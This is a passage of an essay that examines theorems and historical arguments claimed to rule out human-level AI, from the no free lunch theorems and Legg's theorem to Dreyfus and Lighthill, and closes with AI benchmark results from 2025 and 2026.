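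Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests don't prove their thesis. A test that overstates an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent. They predict that machines will fail on tests that developers keep renewing with material absent from the training data. This prediction is useful because test results could refute it, and scores on some tests of unfamiliar tasks have already risen steeply.

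### Uses that nobody can list in advance

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, 2022) also argues that the world is too open-ended for algorithms. It focuses on *affordances*, the opportunities or obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. An engine block is meant to power a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, or deduce the next use from the earlier ones. The paper concludes that algorithms can't find new affordances, so the current algorithmic approach can't reach human-level AI.

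Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are probably right that no complete list of an object's uses exists, but a program doesn't need one. It can consider a use when the need arises, for instance by checking whether an object is hard and heavy enough to break a shell. A fixed set of basic operations can produce descriptions of uses that no programmer thought of, just as a fixed alphabet of 26 letters doesn't limit people to a fixed list of books. They also argue that only organisms have goals of their own. Even if that is true, a machine could find a new way to pursue a goal that someone gave it.

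### The infinite choice barrier

*The Infinite Choice Barrier* (Schlereth, 2025) presents three theorems that supposedly make human-level AI "provably impossible". According to one, no program can compute a new conceptual framework, such as Einstein's replacement for Newton's physics.

A longer post on the barrier defines AGI as a system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level. But its central theorem measures how far a program's answers fall short of the optimal answer to each problem, and people's answers fall short too.

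In *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, Schlereth uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols. A string is *incompressible* if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Schlereth claims that many real problems, especially those involving social meaning, are incompressible, and that therefore no finite algorithm can learn them.

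Most long strings are incompressible. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. But it is hard to prove that a particular string is incompressible. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that a consistent formal system can't prove that any string's complexity exceeds a bound that depends on the system. A record of a conversation could also be easy to follow yet incompressible because of random details that don't matter, such as the exact length of each pause. One reader asked how Schlereth's own brain managed to solve such problems.

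## Proven limits that bind people and machines alike

Schlereth's reader asked how a brain gets around the supposed barrier, and the same question applies to any theorem cited against human-level AI. Several of the most often cited theorems are correct, but a theorem that limits people as much as machines gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of people.

### No free lunch

David Wolpert and others developed the *no free lunch theorems* in the 1990s. Roughly, if we average over every pattern that data could follow, all learning methods do equally well on cases outside their training data.

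Suppose there are four kinds of berry, each either sweet or sour, so there are 16 possible worlds. Two learners have tasted the same two kinds, both sweet, and have to predict the other two. One predicts that they are sweet like the first two, while the other, a contrarian, predicts that they are sour. The table shows how many predictions each learner gets right in the four worlds that are still possible.

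| The other two berries | Predicts sweet, sweet | Predicts sour, sour |
|---|---|---|
| sweet, sweet | 2 | 0 |
| sweet, sour | 1 | 1 |
| sour, sweet | 1 | 1 |
| sour, sour | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both learners average one out of two. The same happens if the first two berries are sour, or if one is sweet and one sour, so no learner does better on average over all 16 worlds than tossing a coin.

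As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, the argument depends on treating all the possibilities as equally likely. If they are, the berries already tasted carry no information about the others, and a person would do no better than a machine. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that a scientist who turns data into hypotheses is also a learning algorithm, so without assumptions about the world we have no basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's.

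Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the theorems as a formal version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after 2100 can't be both. Goodman was asking how people can justify their predictions, and his puzzle has nothing to do with computers.

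Related theorems cover search, such as looking for the highest point of a function. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report exactly when all search methods do equally well on average over a finite set of functions. The functions must be equally likely, and shuffling the values of any function in the set must give a function that is also in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to have this property. A hiker in fog can look for a summit by walking uphill, because neighbouring points on a mountain have similar heights. If we shuffled the heights of every square metre of the Alps, the result would be spikes and pits unlike any real landscape, and walking uphill wouldn't help.

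A successful learner needs a bias that suits the world. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) points out that many standard methods already require one, because the user must supply a model as well as data.

### Chollet's essay on the intelligence explosion

In 2017 François Chollet, the AI researcher who later designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, used the no free lunch theorem to argue against an *intelligence explosion*, in which each machine designs a more capable successor. He reasoned that if no method beats chance across all possible problems, then intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, and human intelligence is specialised for human life.

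Aaronson wrote in *Quickies* that Chollet's essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", annoyed him. He called the theorem trivial, since it only means that nothing outperforms brute-force search on random instances of a problem. Chollet had also argued that people of extraordinary intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. He wrote that computer science has a standard for showing that something is impossible, and that Chollet "doesn't even reach the same galaxy as that standard". He found some valuable criticisms in the essay, but thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil on the other side.

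Aaronson is right about the theorem, because an intelligence explosion would only have to happen in the actual world, which is far from random. Chollet's other arguments don't need the theorem. He held, for example, that most intelligence resides in culture, not in individuals, and a machine might improve slowly if it had to wait for the rest of civilisation. (The essay's title now has "implausibility" in place of "impossibility", which is much easier to defend.) But these arguments are about how quickly machines could improve themselves, and they don't imply that machines can't reach the human level.

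### Whether people have general intelligence

The same theorem came up in December 2025, when the computer scientist Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people are highly specialised and only think of themselves as general. His example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the memory to search many lines of play.

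Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree because of the no free lunch theorem. But he described brains and current AI models as approximate Turing machines, which in theory can learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

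LeCun and three co-authors gave a longer answer in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, and argue that it wouldn't matter if brains were. With limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

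Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no free lunch theorem to argue that AI should specialise, since a system that spreads its resources over unrelated tasks will do worse than one that concentrates on a few. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that real problems mostly produce data with simple patterns, and that neural networks prefer simple patterns too. In their experiments, networks designed for images could also compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. If a preference for simplicity helps in so many fields, one learner can handle many kinds of problem, and Goldblum and colleagues think this justifies the trend towards using fewer kinds of model. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, which depends on how much real tasks have in common.

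Whether LeCun or Hassabis is right hardly matters for human-level AI, because if people are specialists, a machine only has to match specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition of AGI based on the versatility of a well-educated adult misuses the word "general" and aims too low, but they don't claim that such a machine is impossible to build.

However, Hassabis's claim about learning anything computable needs a correction. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, proved that no single program can learn everything computable.

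### Ideal learning and its cost

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction. It weights every program that could have produced the data so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose the data are 0101010101. A 20-bit program that repeats "01" forever fits them, and so does a 30-bit program that prints "01" five times and then only 1s. The first has 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight of the second, so the method strongly favours 0 as the next digit. Its predictions quickly become nearly perfect for any sequence that a program can generate.

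No computer can carry out this method exactly. It would have to determine which programs eventually print the data and which run forever without printing it, and doing that for every program would require solving the halting problem. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the method to an ideal agent called *AIXI*, which chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but the number of steps doubles with each bit added to the length limit. With a limit of 1,000 bits, each decision would take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

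People don't carry out Solomonoff's method either, so a machine can match them without it. Approximations of it can also be useful. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built one that learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man, without being given the rules.

### Legg's theorem

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether some computable method could be nearly as simple and general as Solomonoff's. He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A program *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time, memory and data that takes.

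For every such program, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. To generate the sequence, we run the program and write down the opposite of each prediction. Suppose a program predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It starts by predicting 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0. Now there is a tie, so it predicts 0 and the next digit is 1. The result is 101010..., a simple alternating pattern. A better program will learn this pattern, but the same method will generate another sequence that the better program gets wrong at every step.

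So no program can learn every computable sequence. Hassabis's claim is still true in a weaker sense, because for each computable sequence there is some program that predicts it. The limit also applies to any person a computer can simulate, because a program that contains the simulation can generate a sequence that the person always predicts wrongly.

Legg then used these contrarian sequences to measure how complex a good predictor has to be:

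1. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence that programs of up to *n* bits can generate.
2. The program that generates its contrarian sequence consists of the predictor plus a little extra code, say *c* bits.
3. The predictor can't learn that sequence, so the program that generates it must be longer than *n* bits.
4. So the predictor itself must be longer than *n* − *c* bits.

A powerful predictor therefore can't be simple. Legg also proved that predictors this powerful exist and need only slightly more than *n* bits.

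Beyond a certain *n*, however, nobody can prove that a particular predictor is one of them. Suppose someone could prove, for *n* = 1,000,000, that a certain predictor learns all the sequences in question. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print the predictor it is about. This program needs a fixed amount of code and about 20 bits to specify the number 1,000,000, so it would be a very short description of the predictor. But by Legg's first result, such a predictor has no description much shorter than a million bits, so the proof can't exist. Legg estimated that for reasonable formal systems, these proofs become impossible when *n* is only around 1,000.

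This result means that nobody will derive an extremely general learner from a short, elegant theory and prove that it works. Legg concluded that research on very general learners must eventually become mainly experimental. He also extended the result to programs that learn from rewards.

The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from building such learners. Trained neural networks contain billions of numbers, so they can easily be complex enough, and developers choose between them by testing.

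The sequences that require complex predictors are also very unusual. Legg showed that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate. A sequence it cannot learn must be extremely slow to generate, and its hundredth digit might take more than 10³⁰ steps. The predictor itself would take far too long to be useful, so computing time is a more serious limit on real learners than the one in the theorem.

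### Whether language models must make things up

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a fluent but false statement. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that every computable language model must hallucinate. Their proof uses much the same construction as Legg's.

The proof assumes that some computable function gives the correct answer to every question, and it counts any other output as a hallucination. Given a list of models, it chooses this function so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

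The list could also include a program that simulates a person, who would then be wrong about infinitely many questions too. The proof defines the correct answers as ones the models don't give, whereas a real fact, such as the capital of France, doesn't depend on what a language model outputs. The theorem therefore rules out a machine that is right about everything under every possible definition of "right", but not one that makes fewer mistakes than people do.

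*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues, is more informative. (Adam Kalai works at OpenAI and is not the Gil Kalai who doubts quantum computers.) The paper analyses models that have learned only to imitate a large body of text. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so producing them is at least as hard as recognising them. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help with either task. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect such a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

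People can't work out a stranger's birthday either, but they can admit that they don't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that a machine can do this too, so hallucination isn't inevitable. A machine can also look the birthday up. The researchers blame the persistence of hallucination partly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", while a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost nine, a model could expect to gain points by guessing only if it was more than 90% sure.

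### What a transformer can do in one pass

Most of today's language models are *transformers*, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new word or piece of a word. A transformer can therefore perform only a limited number of sequential steps in a single pass.

Suppose a ball is hidden under one of five cups, and the task is to work out where it ends up from a written list of swaps such as "cup 2 with cup 5". In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a result about transformers of limited numerical precision. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, their result implies that no such transformer of fixed depth can do this task in one pass for lists of every length.

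As with other results of this kind, the theorem doesn't establish how long the list must be before the transformer fails. One way to save layers is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,000 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds. If each round took three layers, a transformer with 99 layers would have enough depth for more than eight billion swaps.

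People have a similar limit. Nobody can tell at a glance where the ball ends up after a list of 1,000 cup swaps, but people can work it out by following the list one swap at a time. A language model can do the same if it writes down the ball's position after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are the problems ordinary programs can solve quickly. The result shows that suitable network settings exist, but training may not find them.

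Tools extend these abilities. A model that follows a universal Turing machine's rules, using external memory as the tape, can carry out any computation. Dale Schuurmans demonstrated this in 2023 with an existing language model, without retraining it. The remaining limits, such as the halting problem, apply to every computer, and nobody has shown that people escape them.

### Rice's theorem and the certification of intelligence

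In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can examine an arbitrary program and always determine whether its behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that none has.

Suppose we had a checker that could tell whether any given program correctly adds two numbers. To find out whether a program P ever stops on an input *x*, we could write a new program that takes two numbers, runs P on *x*, ignores the result and then adds the numbers. The new program adds correctly if P stops, and otherwise never produces an answer. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

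Rice's theorem limits what we can recognise in an arbitrary program, but we can still construct programs with the properties we want, as programmers do when they write a correct addition program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) rely on this difference in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. No program can check whether an arbitrary AI model behaves as its designers intend, but they argue that people can build models from operations they have already proved safe.

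In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes two further restrictions. Rice's theorem covers only what a program does, not features of its code such as its length. And a program can determine whether a single system of fixed, finite size is safe, though this may take far too long.

Majumdar (2026) applies Rice's theorem to general intelligence in *The Relativity of AGI*. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the frequency of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of time and other resources. He claims that no program can correctly determine whether every possible agent is or is not an AGI.

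This result can't be evidence that AGI is impossible, because its proof assumes that at least one agent has the property and at least one lacks it. If no agent could be an AGI, certification would be easy, because a program that always answered "no" would be right every time.

The proof also seems to have a gap. Rice's theorem depends on programs that might run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within their budgets. If the list of tasks is finite and each agent gets a limited number of steps per task, a certifier can run the agent on every task and will always finish, though this might be hopelessly slow.

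Majumdar also argues that general ability is fragile. Suppose an agent must succeed on at least 95% of tasks to count as general, and it always fails one of them. If that task comes to make up 6% of the total, the agent no longer qualifies. In Majumdar's theorem, the change in the mix of tasks has to be larger than the permitted failure rate, here 5%, although he writes that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect. A person who always fails some task would be just as fragile.

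He makes a stronger point when he complains that people predict AGI without specifying which tasks they mean. A forecaster can fix this by naming the tasks, and a tester can then sample from them. If an agent succeeds on all 300 tasks in a random sample, the tester can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of the named tasks. Employers and universities also judge people by samples of their work, because nobody has a program that certifies people either.

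## How earlier claims fared, and what the machines of 2026 show

We can test a narrower claim without deciding whether any machine has general intelligence. For example, a single program that translates a certain sentence refutes the claim that no program can translate it. Critics of AI have made claims like this since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check some of the best-known ones.

### The box in the pen

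The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first full-time researcher in machine translation in 1951. By the end of the decade he thought his colleagues were pursuing an unattainable goal. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) based his case on a simple story. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen."

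A "pen" can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could determine the meaning of any word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it will wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

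Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why they couldn't give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this idea "utterly chimerical", because it would require a universal encyclopedia, and people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. He granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the right circumstances.

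Bar-Hillel's demonstration was not a proof, because he showed that existing programs lacked a kind of knowledge that translators need and inferred that no program could have it. He usually ruled out high-quality automatic translation only for "the foreseeable future", but in Bar-Hillel (1962) he wrote that fully automatic translation "will never approach" the quality of a qualified human translator's work.

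The cautious version was right. In 1966 a review by the US National Academy of Sciences found that large sums had produced very little of use, and machine translation remained poor for decades. The stronger version now looks wrong. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test of similar puzzles, such as working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." By 2019 programs could solve about 90% of the original set.

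Engineers trained neural networks to predict words from the words around them, and the networks picked up many facts about the sizes of things without anyone writing the encyclopedia. This method is closer to Weaver's suggestion than to anything Bar-Hillel considered promising. Bar-Hillel's longer report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, criticises the "overestimation of statistics" in one section.

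It is harder to say whether machines match professional translators on every kind of document. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft claimed that their system matched them on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then asked professional translators to compare whole articles instead of single sentences, and the translators preferred the human versions. The 2024 findings of the main annual machine translation competition are subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

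### A theorem with a guess attached

Unlike Bar-Hillel, the best-known critics of early neural networks had several theorems. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the *perceptron*, a machine that classifies pictures. It runs many small tests on a picture and outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of the results passes a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights.

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied what such machines can compute with any choice of weights. The standard illustration of their results is *exclusive-or*, which means answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The lecture slides *Limitations & Breakthroughs* show why a single perceptron that weighs each input separately can't do this. Suppose it answers 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is zero or more, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the inputs. It then has to satisfy four conditions:

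| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | *b* < 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* ≥ 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≥ 0. Since *b* is negative, subtracting it from the left side makes that side larger, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions.

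A second layer solves the problem. One unit switches on if at least one input is 1, and another switches on only if both are. A third unit subtracts the second result from the first and outputs 1 if the difference is 1. For the inputs 1 and 1, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the output is 0, which is correct.

Minsky and Papert's own theorems go much further than this. One is about determining whether a figure is all in one piece, using tests that each cover only a small patch of it. One such figure has three long horizontal lines, one above another, with a short stroke at each end joining the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If both strokes join it to the top line, the bottom line is separate and the figure is in two pieces. Moving either stroke to the bottom line connects all three lines. Moving both leaves the top line separate, so the figure is in two pieces again.

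Suppose the perceptron answers "connected" when its total is above 0, and correctly gives the first figure a total of −1. Moving either the left or the right stroke alone must then raise the total by more than 1. Since no test covers both ends, moving both strokes raises the total by more than 2. The new total is above 1, so the perceptron wrongly answers "connected".

This proof is still valid for every machine of the type it describes, but it doesn't cover machines with more layers. In the last chapter of the book, Minsky and Papert reported their "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject it.

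According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of an online course, many people believed that the two men had proved their results about neural networks in general, although they had proved them only about single-layer perceptrons. Papert (1988) wrote that people read their book as a proof that the neural network approach was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this".

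The guess was wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wide attention to *backpropagation*, a method that works out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Nearly all leading AI systems now use networks with many layers trained this way.

Minsky and Papert also considered the objection that people are universal learners and so a counterexample to their doubts about general learning machines. They answered that brains start with a great deal of structure, and that fast learning requires it. This answer has held up better than their guess about layers, though engineers have managed with less built-in structure than Minsky and Papert probably expected. People also find it hard to tell whether a figure is connected. The book's cover shows two spirals, only one of which is in one piece, and few readers can tell which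 without tracing the lines.

### Explosions, loops and know-how

In 1972 the British government's main funder of university science asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. In his survey, published in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he blamed the field's disappointments largely on the *combinatorial explosion*. A program that knows 1,000 facts can combine them in about 8 × 10¹² groups of five, and one that knows 10,000 facts can form about 100,000 times as many. Lighthill called this a "general obstacle" to building systems that organise a large body of knowledge for themselves.

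The arithmetic is correct, but it leads to failure only if a program has to try most of the combinations. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his review of the survey, the computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start. He explained that "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it.

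Lighthill knew that heuristics worked, but he thought they depended on knowledge that people had put into the program. He considered this dependence a serious setback for the more ambitious hopes. AlphaZero later showed that a program can acquire such knowledge by itself.

His verdicts on particular tasks also went out of date. He wrote that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach", and that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By the late 1990s neural networks were reading millions of cheques a day, and people could buy software that took dictation at a normal speaking pace. The report still did a lot of damage, because British academic leaders and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

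McCarthy wasn't a reliable forecaster either. Lighthill had complained that chess programs played only like experienced amateurs. McCarthy mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if they were no better by 1978. That year the chess master David Levy won a match against the best program and collected on the bet.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a more ambitious argument in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had hired him to evaluate its AI research (Brey, 2001). He divided intelligent activities into four areas. He thought digital computers were suited to two of them, rote association and simple formal problems such as tic-tac-toe. He called everyday activities such as understanding language "totally intractable", and complex formal games such as chess and go "amenable to only a small extent".

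Dreyfus argued that attempts to spell out what people know lead to loops. A chess program needs a definition of "danger", but whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether a forced checkmate is near. Each of those may depend on which pieces are in danger. A programmer can stop the loop only by using crude definitions, and then the program plays badly. Language has the same problem, since the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of the others. He thought people avoid the loop because they can leave things vague until a decision requires more precision. In his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, he added that this ability rests on practical skills that people acquire by using their bodies.

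In chess, crude definitions were good enough. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Language required a different solution. A modern language model represents each word by a long list of numbers and adjusts all the lists together, layer by layer, so it doesn't have to settle any word's meaning before the others. A digital machine can store the number 0.7 as easily as a 0 or a 1, so it can represent degrees of likelihood or similarity. Dreyfus was therefore wrong to believe that such a machine could handle only discrete, unambiguous information.

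Dreyfus called his paper "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" because he thought AI researchers resembled alchemists. The alchemists had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this early success led them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus was answering the computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had written that nobody had offered evidence, a logical argument or a theorem showing an "insurmountable hurdle". Opponents of strong AI still face a similar challenge. Dreyfus replied that the field's difficulties suggested that a boundary was near.

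Dreyfus's comparison with alchemy is a good one, though it doesn't entirely favour him. Alchemists kept failing because lead and gold are different elements, and chemical reactions can't turn one element into another. But that principle rules out only chemical methods. Physicists at CERN have since turned lead nuclei into gold in a particle accelerator, in amounts far too small to see. Dreyfus's claim was similarly limited. He thought progress on the hard areas would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", modelled on the brain. Neural networks do resemble brains more closely than the programs he criticised, but they run on digital computers.

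### What the sceptics got right

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known predictions, including Dreyfus's, and tried to judge each by what people could have known when it was made. They found the accuracy of Dreyfus's paper all the more impressive because he had no background in computing. He correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade, and he identified ambiguity and context as problems that would take far longer to solve than researchers thought. The main criticism in *AI prediction case study 2*, the version of this assessment that Armstrong posted online, is that Dreyfus pushed his predictions too far.

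Armstrong and his co-authors were harder on the 1955 Dartmouth proposal. Four leading experts wrote it, with a clear and detailed plan, and expected a summer's work to significantly advance at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong's team thought plausible predictions had rarely turned out so wrong, and drew the general lesson that experts are overconfident.

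Their own assessment shows how quickly such judgements can date. They wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, which included using language and solving problems then reserved for people. That was fair at the time, but few people would now say the language task is still incomplete.

The sceptics were therefore good judges of the methods they had examined and of the next few years. They went wrong when they extended their conclusions to untried methods. Dreyfus's later work partly recognises this. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguished researchers who tried to capture intelligence in logic from those who tried to simulate neurons and used statistics. Most of Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 objections apply only to the first group.

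### A collapse on puzzles

In June 2025 a similar dispute took about a week to reach the stage that had taken decades for *Perceptrons*. Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of "reasoning models", which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tested the models on puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

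The reasoning models did better than ordinary language models on puzzles of medium size, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure made little difference.

Critics responded almost at once. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Alex Lawsen wrote with the help of an AI model, pointed out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of travellers and a three-person boat have no solution, yet the study had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that the longest answers wouldn't fit within the models' output limits. When he asked the models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, they could write one.

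Lawsen later explained that his paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Output limits explain only part of the result. The models could write about 64,000 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If each move takes ten tokens, writing out the solution for ten disks needs roughly 10,000 tokens, while 13 disks need about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models failed at sizes well within it.

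Shojaee and colleagues found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure without external tools. Most people couldn't recite 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would use real disks or write a program. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, answered that general AI ought to combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable goal, but it requires more than human-level performance.

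### Why the famous cases mislead

People retell these cases largely because the claims failed. When someone correctly predicts that a method won't work, researchers usually drop the method, and the prediction is forgotten. So we can't conclude from this history that every claimed barrier to AI eventually falls.

Suppose critics made 100 claims and half were right. If historians retell 40 of the 50 that failed but only 5 of the 50 that held up, 89% of the claims a reader sees will be wrong. To measure how often claimed barriers fail, someone would have to list the claims in advance, follow all of them, and count those about the distant future as undecided.

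The failed predictions of AI's supporters are just as famous. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

The cases also concern single tasks. A barrier to human-level AI might appear only when one machine has to do everything people do, and success at many separate tasks would then be weak evidence against such a barrier. The record is better evidence about arguments that no method can succeed because all the known ones fail. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus both argued this way, and so did Minsky and Papert when they went beyond their theorems.

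### What machines could do by October 2026

One of the steepest recent rises in AI scores is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve every game. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored below 1%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

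On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models. The higher one comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to help the model manage its memory of the game. The difference suggests that some of the remaining difficulty was in the surrounding software, which engineers can change. It isn't progress, since both results are from the same day.

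FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. The two scores are for different sets of problems, but corrections alone can't plausibly explain a rise of that size.

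These problems have known answers, so they don't test whether a machine can discover anything. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported and OpenAI acknowledged. A computer check can't establish that a theorem is interesting, or that its formal statement matches the accompanying text. By 7 October mathematicians had had only a day with the manuscripts, so it was too early to judge most of them.

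AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with another model on one of the papers ended similarly. The study covered only two papers and came out before GPT-6 Astra, but it suggests that solving a well-posed problem is different from deciding what would count as a worthwhile answer.

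AI agents also score low on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether they can operate a computer, when only fully completed tasks count. An agent can get most of the steps right and still not finish the job, and a nearly finished job may be worth little to an employer.

### Whether human-level AI already exists

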